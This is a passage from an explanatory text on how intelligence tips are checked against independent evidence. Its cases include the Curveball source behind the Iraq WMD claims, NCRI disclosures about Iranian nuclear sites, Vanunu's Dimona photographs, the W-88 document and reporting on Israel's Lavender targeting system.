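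| An Iraqi major who had defected | 1 | The DIA had issued a warning that he was a fabricator in May 2002 |

The major had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The CIA and a foreign service soon concluded that he was inventing his story. The DIA sent out a warning about him but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the connection themselves. By July 2002 they were using the report again. The October estimate took his claim from an article in *Vanity Fair*, which had quoted him as an unnamed defector. A DIA official who knew of the warning attended meetings on 2 and 3 February to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that the passage about the major referred to the man in the warning.

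Without the major, the case for the laboratories rested on Janabi's 95 reports and one short report each from two other people. Nobody had yet exposed those two when Powell spoke, but their reports were thin support for a claim made with high confidence. Readers of the estimate could not have known how much of the evidence came from Janabi. The estimate also called him "credible", which most readers would have taken to mean that the agencies trusted him. The agencies apparently meant only that the laboratories he described were technically possible.

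### Warnings that did not reach Powell

The CIA had received several warnings by then. In early 2001 the Germans reported that Janabi was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators. The CIA's weapons analysts saw both messages and remained confident in him. Analysts at other agencies did not see the reports of problems in handling him.

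In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked a German representative over lunch whether the Americans could meet Janabi. According to Drumheller, the German replied that Janabi was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny having said so. Tenet disputes this in his memoir, writing that the German, years later, denied using the word "fabricator" and recalled warning only that Janabi was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even the milder version was a reason for caution. Drumheller passed the message on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the analysts had plenty of other evidence.

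On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Janabi. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that the CIA should not rely on him. His reports had improved suspiciously over time, she said, and he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst defended him just as strongly. The assistant deferred to the analyst, and his summary gave five reasons for believing Janabi:

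- His reports were detailed and technical.
- Other intelligence confirmed that places he described existed.
- UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".
- American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked.
- Another émigré had reported that Iraq filled munitions from a mobile facility.

Only the last of these came close to confirming that Iraq had mobile laboratories, and it depended on the man who later contradicted himself. An Iraqi engineer with a good imagination could have supplied the others. Henoch similarly argued that the confirmed details showed only that Janabi had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public material. The summary did mention that the Germans might be losing confidence in him.

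Henoch had been blunt in the meeting, but her email beforehand was milder, so managers who read it without hearing her speak would have received a weaker warning. The email said that the Germans had developed some doubts and that the CIA had been unable to vet Janabi, but also that he had some access to some of the information and had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". She says that James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, then told her that judging Janabi was a matter for analysts. Pavitt does not remember the meeting but agrees that he would have taken that view. The DIA's collectors had taken the same view, but the analysts were in no position to investigate Janabi himself.

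On 20 December the CIA's Berlin station sent a cable forwarding a letter to Tenet from the head of the BND. In the letter, the Germans again refused access to Janabi but agreed to public use of his claims as long as the Americans protected him. Tenet says that the cable went to Drumheller and that nobody showed him the letter. On 27 January 2003 the station warned that the Germans had been unable to verify the reports, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using them on such an important subject.

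Accounts of the final days conflict. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in person that the source was probably a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true". McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and his calendar does not show it. Henoch and Pavitt both recalled hearing about it at around that time, but from Drumheller himself, so they cannot independently confirm it. McLaughlin does recall questioning the weapons analyst about Janabi in January or February and receiving strong assurances. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before Powell's speech, but Tenet says he only asked for a phone number.

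The WMD Commission concluded that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, perhaps not in full, and found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell about them. In 2011 Powell complained that the CIA and DIA had not told him the source was unreliable, according to the Maldives Independent's *Former senior US officials admit Iraqi WMD source was unreliable* (2011).

### How the story fell apart

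In April and May 2003 American and allied forces found two trailers in Iraq. Janabi picked out parts in photographs of them that he said resembled those in the laboratories he had described, and the CIA announced that the trailers were probably mobile weapons plants. His identification did not corroborate his account, since a fabricator would also have had reason to claim to recognise them. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

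CIA analysts who went to Iraq that summer spoke to the people Janabi had worked with. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed their office had begun the secret programme. The people he had named as its designers had never heard of him. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident, and travel records later confirmed this.

By the end of October 2003 the analysts in Iraq thought his reports were "all false". Some of their colleagues still believed him, and CIA managers were slow to concede. One analyst who made the case against Janabi told the commission that an office director had accused him of "making waves" and that he was then asked to leave the weapons centre. The Germans agreed to let the CIA question Janabi after Tenet intervened, although several senior BND officers threatened to resign over it. CIA interviewers met him in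 March 2004 and asked about the wall, which he couldn't explain.

The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him. In a February 2011 interview with the *Guardian*, reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), he admitted lying but gave a nobler motive. He said he had a problem with Saddam's government and that the BND had given him a chance to "fabricate something to topple the regime", according to Arab News' *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence* (2011).

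By then the travel records had made the lie hard to dispute, but his explanation deserves less trust. Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011), a translated German report, says he denied everything to CNN as late as the end of 2007. It also describes him as astounded that Powell had used his story, which does not fit well with a plan to bring down a government. The CIA's account also better explains why he lost interest once he could stay in Germany. Musings on Iraq (2011), a history blog, adds that the BND gave him a house, a car and a monthly stipend, and that his wife and children received asylum.

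### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, an Iraqi much better placed than Curveball, had given a different account in 1995. He was Saddam's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries before he fled to Jordan that August. On 22 August he talked to UN and IAEA officials in Amman for about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the UN inspectors' record of the meeting, records that an inspector asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, and Kamel replied "nothing remained". He said that the missiles were gone too, though Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds and was hiding two launchers. *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, quotes him saying later in the interview that all of Iraq's biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons "were destroyed".

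Kamel was essentially right about the biological and chemical stocks. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had got rid of them soon after the 1991 Gulf War, and that Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the biological ones. So Kamel knew the facts first-hand, while Janabi had lost his job before most of the events he described.

There were sensible reasons to treat Kamel with caution. He told the inspectors he was disclosing everything so that Iraq could "return to normal". The UN was keeping sanctions on Iraq until it disarmed, so he had a motive to say the weapons were gone. His denial also matched the government's, and a loyal official would have made it whether or not it was true. He first said that the destruction came after the inspectors arrived, then that it came before. When an IAEA official mentioned a rushed 1990 project to build a nuclear bomb, which Iraq had itself admitted,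 Kamel said it was "not true". But he also revealed the hidden launchers and described secret nuclear work, which would have been odd for someone sent to reassure the inspectors.

Kamel's information was also old by 2002. It could not show what Iraq had done after August 1995, and Janabi's story was mostly about later years. Kamel's account was therefore much better evidence against the hidden stocks analysts still believed in than against new laboratories. The CIA's weapons analysts had even judged in 2001 that Iraq felt able to admit its old biological programme in 1995 because it was already planning the mobile one. Nobody could ask Kamel about the laboratories, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and been killed within days.

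Before the Gulf War, American intelligence estimated that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. After Kamel defected, Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 litres. Analysts gave more weight to this proof that Iraq had lied on a huge scale than to Kamel's statement that it no longer had the weapons it had lied about.

Few people outside government could weigh the two claims, because Kamel's interview stayed secret until *Newsweek* described it in the weeks before the invasion. The magazine reported that the inspectors had kept quiet to bluff Saddam into revealing more, according to Democracy Now!, an American news programme. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". The inspectors' record shows that *Newsweek* reported Kamel's words correctly.

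### The assumptions that came before Curveball

The WMD Commission blamed the error about biological weapons above all on what analysts already believed about Iraq. Much evidence supports this view. The agencies were also wrong about nuclear weapons, mainly because they misread a purchase of aluminium tubes that were meant for rockets, and about chemical weapons, because they misread satellite images of activity at ammunition depots. Janabi had not reported on either subject. In 1999, before any of his reports arrived, the agencies had judged that Iraq was "revitalizing" its biological programme.

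The same belief led officials to dismiss people who told the truth. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons, and one explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Collectors tended to treat such statements as disinformation and did not pursue them. In 12 years, the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

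Iraq had given reasons for suspicion. It had obstructed inspectors for years, and many of its own generals thought it had hidden weapons. The CIA's internal review in 2006 faulted its analysts for failing to see events from the point of view of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive, which obtained the document. Saddam wanted relief from sanctions, but he also wanted his enemies to fear him, so he acted as if he had weapons to hide.

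Political pressure is a rival explanation. The commission found no case where pressure had changed an analyst's judgement, though it thought some analysts expected dissent to be unwelcome. Its evidence came largely from the analysts themselves, who may have been unaware of how much the approaching war affected them, or unwilling to admit it.

Still, Janabi's reports were the main reason the agencies moved from saying Iraq "could" have biological weapons to saying it "has" them. The reports also affected the chemical judgement. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until the reports changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Proper checks on Janabi would probably have returned the biological judgement to "could" and made the chemical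 one less certain, but they would not have corrected the nuclear judgement or led anyone to ask whether Saddam had disarmed.

### What the agencies changed

In February 2004 Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, announced that operations officers would have to tell analysts more about sources' identities and possible motives (The New York Times, 2004). An internal review had found several cases in which analysts thought multiple sources had confirmed a claim about Iraqi weapons when it had come from only one. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry cites that finding, from a *Washington Post* report, in its chapter *The search for WMD*.

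Tenet had given his staff 30 days to find a permanent solution. Four months later the CIA still had no plan in place, according to OODA Loop (2004). The agency introduced fuller descriptions of sources in September 2004. The old descriptions could be nearly useless. One report on Niger's alleged uranium sales described its source as "a contact with excellent access" who had no established record. A reader could not have guessed that this was a retired American ambassador repeating what former officials in Niger had told him.

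The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It made 74 recommendations, including that the new director of national intelligence have real power over the separate agencies and that policymakers press analysts on what they did not know. The commission also asked Bush to rethink his daily intelligence briefing, because its alarming headlines and repeated use of questionable information had overstated the case. Several short items from one source, delivered over several mornings, could easily look like growing confirmation. The report's Iraq chapter called for groups of analysts whose job would be to argue against the accepted view.

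The DIA had already begun to reissue a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached. Agencies also had to review a source's reliability before supplying that source for a national estimate. By April 2006 officials were describing greater openness about sources as "showing our homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Office Gives Dissenters Their Due*.

These changes deal well with the major's report, which survived because of poor record-keeping, but they would have helped less with Janabi. The CIA's weapons analysts had read the complaints about his behaviour and believed him anyway, so the WMD Commission suggested that analysts and collectors also needed to talk to each other more. It also warned that allied services can unknowingly confirm one another's mistakes when they exchange reports without saying where they came from. In March 2005, ten months after withdrawing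 Janabi's reports, the CIA's weapons centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme.

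## Checking a tip against independent evidence

Before the Iraq war, four sources seemed to confirm that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, but 95 of their 98 reports came from one of them, codenamed Curveball. A report corroborates a tip only if it does not depend on the same source, so an officer needs to find out where each supporting report originated before counting it.

### When two reports are really one

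Two pieces of evidence are independent if no single lie or mistake could have produced both. A shared informant is the most obvious problem, but two analysts may also rely on the same bad translation or mislabelled satellite image. Independence has to be checked for each claim separately. If two engineers at one laboratory report a secret training run, each may have seen the chips, but both may have learned the model's purpose from the same manager. The government then has two independent sources for the chips but only one for the purpose.

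Another claim about Iraq shows how allied services can confirm one another's mistakes, as the WMD Commission warned. In 2001 and 2002 Italian military intelligence sent the CIA reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium there. In March 2003 the IAEA announced that the papers behind the story were forgeries. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Also in March 2003, the Americans learned that the French had based their assessment on the same papers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report.

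Public sources can have the same problem. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and his students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than American intelligence had estimated. They were wrong, but the Pentagon had to spend time rechecking its own figures, according to Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, traced one high estimate they had cited back through several Chinese publications to an internet post from 1995.

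The best way to detect circular reporting is to trace each report to the person who first saw or heard what it describes. Intelligence services rarely tell each other who their sources are, but they may be willing to answer a narrower question, such as whether their source is an Iraqi engineer living in Germany. Dates also help, because a report that appears only after a newspaper has published the same claim may be repeating the newspaper.

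A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct detail. Suppose an honest witness has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a certain detail wrong in a particular way. Two witnesses who never spoke would both make that mistake in about 1 case in 100. If the second copied the first, both reports would contain it in about 1 case in 10, so finding it in both multiplies the odds of copying by ten. Separate witnesses would both get the detail right in 81 cases out of 100, and a witness and a copyist in 90, so a shared correct detail raises those odds by only about 11%.

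Independence is not enough if a fabricator could easily have got the same detail right, as with the real places that Curveball described.

### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group that wanted to bring down Iran's government, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Its statement, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), names front companies, directors and street addresses. It also contains sweeping claims, such as that Iran led its region in making biological weapons. The group's officials called Natanz a fuel production plant and research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). The group did not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

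| What the NCRI claimed in August 2002 | What became known later |
|---|---|
| A secret nuclear site near Natanz | Iran declared two plants there in February 2003 |
| The site would produce nuclear fuel | Both plants were for enriching uranium |
| A heavy water project at Arak | Iran confirmed it in February 2003 |
| A front company, "Kala-Electric", handled Natanz | Iran admitted that Kalaye Electric's workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts |
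| Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years | Iran carried out no test in the following two decades |

The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a Washington research group, used the NCRI's information to find both sites and bought satellite images of them. On 12 December it judged that Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and most likely to hold gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The images were independent evidence that someone was building a large facility there, because the NCRI could not have influenced what a satellite photographed. The judgement about centrifuges was less clearly independent. Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* notes that the institute relied on both images and "other sources" for Natanz. If those sources were government officials, their information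 might have had the same origin as the NCRI's.

Iran itself confirmed the existence of the two enrichment plants to the IAEA's director general when he visited on 21 and 22 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). More than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings were already in place at the smaller plant, and Iran planned to install over 50,000 centrifuges at the larger one. The admission was credible because Iran had kept the plants quiet and had no reason to invent them.

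Iran's admission did not confirm the NCRI's allegation that the plants were for weapons. Building them in secret was not necessarily a breach either, because the rules Iran had accepted at the time required it to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The failures the agency reported that June concerned the undeclared uranium from 1991 and what Iran had done with it.

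### Who found Natanz first

The United States probably knew about Natanz before the NCRI's press conference. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, write that Washington reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret activities nearly three months beforehand. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis quotes a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that the Americans had given the IAEA the sites' coordinates about six months earlier. IAEA staff then studied commercial satellite photographs of the sites. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press.

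It is much less clear how the NCRI found out, and there are three main accounts:

- The NCRI credited its own research and the network inside Iran of the People's Mojahedin, the militant group to which it is closely tied.
- Lewis thinks that someone leaked American intelligence to the group, which then got the details wrong. The mistake about fuel fits this account, but it would also fit an Iranian contact who had seen the building work and didn't know its purpose.
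- ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in August 2025 that Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, discovered the site in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group. Its article drew on interviews with ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials, who had reason to want credit for the discovery.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* had already called the Israeli account "widely believed" in 2011, but a widespread belief can start from a single rumour. The accounts could also all be partly true. The NCRI's statement described a quarrel between Iran's atomic energy organisation and the local governor's office, which had complained that nobody would tell it what the site was for. A local contact is more likely than a satellite to have picked that up, though nobody outside has confirmed the quarrel.

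If American officials briefed the IAEA and also, directly or indirectly, gave the NCRI its information, the two warnings came from one source and did not corroborate each other. The NCRI's press conference was still useful because it made the claim public. When ElBaradei met Iran's vice president in September 2002, he asked about sites "as reported in the media" and did not have to mention a confidential American briefing.

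### The NCRI's next secret site

On 24 February 2015, while American and Iranian negotiators were trying to reach a nuclear agreement, the NCRI claimed to have made another discovery. It said Iran had been enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges in tunnels under a site in north-eastern Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3. Citing more than 200 intelligence reports, the group said Iran had built the tunnels between 2004 and 2008. *Kerry defends Iran negotiations before Congress* (Lee, 2015) reported that the group offered no proof and that its 2010 claim about a nuclear site at Qazvin had never been substantiated.

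The next day, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, seemed to give the story some support. He told a congressional committee that the United States was "well aware" of the facility and had it on a list, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. But he didn't say what the facility was, and intelligence services keep lists of places they have checked and found harmless.

Phil Baxter, a doctoral student, compared the claim with satellite images in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), which Lewis published on his blog.

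| If the claim were true, one would expect | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| Building work between 2004 and 2008 | Ground undisturbed since 2004 |
| A heavy electricity supply, as at Natanz | No substation or high-voltage lines |
| Ventilation that warms the ground | No distinct melted patches in the winter snow |
| Lorries delivering uranium gas | No vehicle in more than a dozen images over ten years |

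The undisturbed ground is the strongest evidence against the tip, because it contradicts the group's own dates. The missing substation counts heavily against a full enrichment plant but less against a small laboratory. Baxter made the same point about lorries. David Albright, whose institute had identified Natanz, pointed out that Iran could have hidden small-scale research in an ordinary warehouse, without expensive tunnels.

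The NCRI had also shown a photograph of a lead-lined door, which it said stopped radiation from escaping. Enriched uranium gives off mostly alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper will stop, so a centrifuge hall doesn't need a lead door. Defense One reports that Lewis's team found the same photograph on an Iranian company's commercial website. The team also built a 3-D model, which suggested that the supposed hall was too small for the machinery, and traced someone who had visited the site. Matiran, the company there, made identity documents, as Iran had said, and regularly invited foreign contractors in.

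A visitor to an office cannot rule out a tunnel beneath it. But the images, the door and the visitor's account came from different sources, so a mistake about one would not have caused a mistake about the others. Together they make the claim very unlikely. The copied photograph also damages the NCRI's credibility, since either somebody deceived the NCRI or the NCRI tried to deceive its audience.

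Someone who judged the NCRI by Natanz would have given its 2015 claim too much credit. If a foreign service supplied the information about Natanz, that success says little about the reliability of the group's own contacts. Later claims deserve the same caution. In May 2025 the group alleged that Iran was extracting tritium, a form of hydrogen used to make nuclear weapons more powerful, at a site in Semnan province. *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks* (Lappin, 2025) reports that Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is highly critical of Iran's government, said Albright and other experts saw no signs of such work. Her statement carries extra weight because her organisation would have welcomed evidence against Iran.

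### Mordechai Vanunu's photographs

The NCRI offered no source whom outsiders could question, whereas Mordechai Vanunu went to a newspaper in person. He had worked for almost nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and left in 1985 with about 60 photographs he had secretly taken inside. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 American study, calls a human source the surest way to find hidden weapons, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them.

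Peter Hounam, a reporter for the London *Sunday Times*, met Vanunu in Sydney in 1986 and brought him to London that September. The newspaper had good reason to be careful, because three years earlier it had bought and begun to publish diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler that turned out to be forged. It sent a reporter to Israel to check Vanunu's background and hired Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had once worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to question him.

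Barnaby interviewed Vanunu over several days, asking the same questions in different ways. Vanunu said he had worked in an underground plant that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, and he described the steps involved. Barnaby concluded that a technician could have learned these details only by doing the work. He also found Vanunu more credible because he admitted when he didn't know something. The newspaper then showed the material to Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American nuclear weapons, who said there should no longer be any doubt that Israel was a nuclear weapons state.

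The two experts were not independent sources on Dimona, since both relied on Vanunu and his photographs, but they did put him through a test that an impostor would probably have failed. Evidence that did not depend on him soon followed. The *Sunday Times* published its story on 5 October 1986, and a week later it quoted Francis Perrin, the former scientific head of France's atomic energy commission, as saying that France had supplied the plant for extracting plutonium. Israel had also captured Vanunu. A woman working for the Mossad had persuaded him to fly to Rome on 30 September, where agents drugged him and took him to Israel. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel would hardly have gone to such trouble over a fantasist, although a state might also prosecute someone who had mixed real secrets with errors.

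One important number remained doubtful. Vanunu said that the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, and from this the newspaper estimated that Israel had between 100 and 200 warheads. A reactor like Dimona's makes roughly one gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces for a day, so

plutonium per year (grams) ≈ reactor power (megawatts) × days in operation

Israel's reactor had an official power of 26 megawatts, enough to make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran for 300 days. Making 40 kilograms would have taken more than 130 megawatts, so either Israel had greatly enlarged the reactor or Vanunu's figure was too high. Many later analysts settled on a power somewhere in between. ProPublica gives a recent estimate of more than 90 warheads, which is below the newspaper's range for 1986. That doesn't prove Vanunu wrong, since Israel could have stopped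 building warheads while it still had plutonium to spare. But his description of the plant he worked in was much more reliable than any estimate of the arsenal based on his figures.

### A controlled source with true documents

In 1995 a Chinese national approached the CIA outside China and volunteered a pile of documents. One of them, which China had classified "Secret", contained design information on the W-88, the warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles, and technical details of about half a dozen other American warheads. By mid-1996 the CIA had decided that the volunteer was working under the direction of Chinese intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview* reproduces this account from the declassified 1999 report of a US House of Representatives committee.

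American analysts concluded that the document contained real information about American warheads, although a controlled source is normally a reason to distrust the material. They could be confident because the United States had designed those warheads and could compare the document with its own secret files, whether or not the volunteer was honest. An officer might have graded this part of the document E1, which means confirmed information from an unreliable source.

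Nobody outside China's government has explained why its intelligence service would reveal what it had stolen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* suggests that the decision may have been a colossal misjudgement, given the uproar that followed in Washington. China might also have wanted to impress the Americans with what it knew, or to build trust in the volunteer before passing false information. The CIA may have been wrong about who controlled the volunteer. The document could be genuine in any of these cases, so its accuracy could not help the CIA choose between them.

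The document also did not show how China had got the information or how much it had benefited. American scientists already suspected, from China's nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, that its new warheads drew on stolen American designs. The document was strong evidence that China had the information but weaker evidence that it had copied a warhead. In May 1999 two senior Energy Department officials gave a Senate committee very different assessments of the damage, and the House committee relied heavily on the more alarming one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*.

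The worst mistakes came in the search for the person who had leaked the design. Energy Department officials had discussed Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as a possible suspect before the document reached them. Their inquiry then wrongly ruled out other people and places that could have been the source. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying for China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him for the nine months he had spent in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The document justified the investigators' certainty that there had been a leak, but nothing in it pointed to Lee.

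An AI company could make the same kind of comparison if a stranger claimed that a rival state had stolen one of its models. It could check a sample of the weights against its own copy, and a match would prove the theft even if the stranger were a spy. The company would still have to work out who took the weights and why someone wanted it to know.

### Lavender

Satellites cannot see a foreign army's targeting software, and outsiders have no original to compare it with. On 3 April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication that strongly opposes Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and, he wrote, had been directly involved with AI targeting.

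The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Two said that the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant. According to the article, the army approved wide use of the system after checking several hundred of its choices by hand and finding about 90 per cent correct.

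If that error rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700. This estimate is uncertain. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, and the officers checked Lavender's choices against the army's own intelligence, which could also be wrong.

The *Guardian* published the officers' accounts on the same day, but Abraham had shared their testimony with the newspaper in advance, so the two articles had the same sources. Readers also could not tell whether the six officers had worked separately or had discussed the system among themselves.

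The army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law. The army thereby confirmed Abraham's claims that Lavender existed and that it dealt with suspected militants. They disagreed over whether it made predictions and how closely people checked its output.

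An Israeli officer had already contradicted the army's statement on the first of these. In February 2023, more than a year before the article, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a public talk at Tel Aviv University. The *Guardian* reported on a recording of it in April 2024. He described software that started from known members of a group, then found and ranked other people with similar characteristics, and said Israel had used it to find Hamas commanders in the Gaza fighting of May 2021. He was promoting his unit's work and could not have known that the talk would later support the army's critics, so his account is strong independent evidence that the army had used AI to identify suspected militants. However, he did not call the tool Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions.

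Other reporting supported the claim about civilian deaths. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, which had reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said its strikes remained lawful. Some of the newspaper's sources might also have spoken to Abraham, but the written order would not have depended on their memories.

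No public evidence of similar quality supports the claim that 20-second checks were general practice or the claim that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. It is also not known how many strikes began with a name from Lavender, or how many of the people killed in those strikes it had misidentified. The officers may be right about all of this, but one officer can truthfully describe a 20-second check without knowing how long other teams took.

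Abraham's later work gives some reason to trust his access to Unit 8200. In August 2025 he and *Guardian* reporters wrote that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the services Israel's defence ministry had been using. Those records showed how much storage the ministry had bought and which AI services it used, but not how long an officer looked at a name before approving a strike. The army could establish that from Lavender's logs, if it kept them.

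## Inspecting sites and demanding records

Nobody outside the Israeli army can read Lavender's logs, because nothing obliges the army to show them. Inspectors have rights that journalists and spies lack. A treaty, a law or a Security Council resolution may require those being inspected to open a building, hand over files or let their staff answer questions. Inspectors can use these rights to answer many questions that a tip leaves open, but they visited Iraq for years without noticing a weapons programme.

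### Iraq's secret work beside inspected reactors

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors checked two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists on the same site were developing machines to enrich uranium for a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, note that the inspections covered only nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could have requested special inspections of other places, but it had never requested one anywhere, and no government had asked it to or offered it evidence about Iraq.

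Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used powerful magnets to separate the lighter atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. The United States had done this during the Second World War, but outside experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to revive, so they weren't looking for it.

After the war, Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and admit inspectors. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later it listed some nuclear material and buildings. The first inspection team arrived on 14 May and visited Tarmiya, a bombed complex north of Baghdad that intelligence analysts had suspected of making centrifuges or missiles. The inspectors ruled out both, but they found a large hall with about 130 one-megawatt power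 transformers beside it, which could supply far more electricity than an ordinary factory would need.

During that visit an Iraqi defector, who said he was an electrical engineer, described a huge project for separating uranium with magnets. His account explained Tarmiya's power supply, and the power supply made his account more credible, because someone inventing the project would have been lucky to choose the one method that fit.

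In May and June, observers saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might have been parts of magnets. On 23 June inspectors photographed boxed equipment through the fence of a military site at Abu Ghraib, but guards refused to let them in. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the site was empty. Inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice, but on 28 June they arrived at a compound near Falluja without warning. Guards again kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove 30 kilometres round the site and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but they kept the film.

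Iraq then assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors spend two days examining it. Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had a large enrichment programme, and on 18 July the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. Later that month Iraq disclosed that it had secretly made a few grams of plutonium using the Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha, one of the two reactors that inspectors had been visiting.

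Iraq still denied trying to build a bomb. Its officials had cleared paper out of almost every site the inspectors visited, but on 23 and 24 September a team led by Kay found design calculations, purchase records and staff lists in two Baghdad buildings. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for several days before agreeing that both sides could copy the papers. The team took about 70,000 pages to Vienna, and these pages proved that the programme was for weapons. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from the time, cites a Pentagon official who credited a recent defector with identifying the building and the room. Davis and Kay write that the inspectors had known of the second building for some time, so the defector may have supplied only the room.

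Even these inspections did not find everything. Davis and Kay suspected a hidden centrifuge site because the materials Iraq had imported were much more sophisticated than the centrifuges it handed over. In 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq produced half a million more pages. The IAEA then confirmed that Iraq had done its centrifuge work at Rashdiya, as the agency had long believed. A newly released progress report covered months that the papers from Baghdad did not, and appeared to show that weapon design work had stopped in January 1991. The inspectors had therefore missed part of the programme's history, but not an active weapons project.

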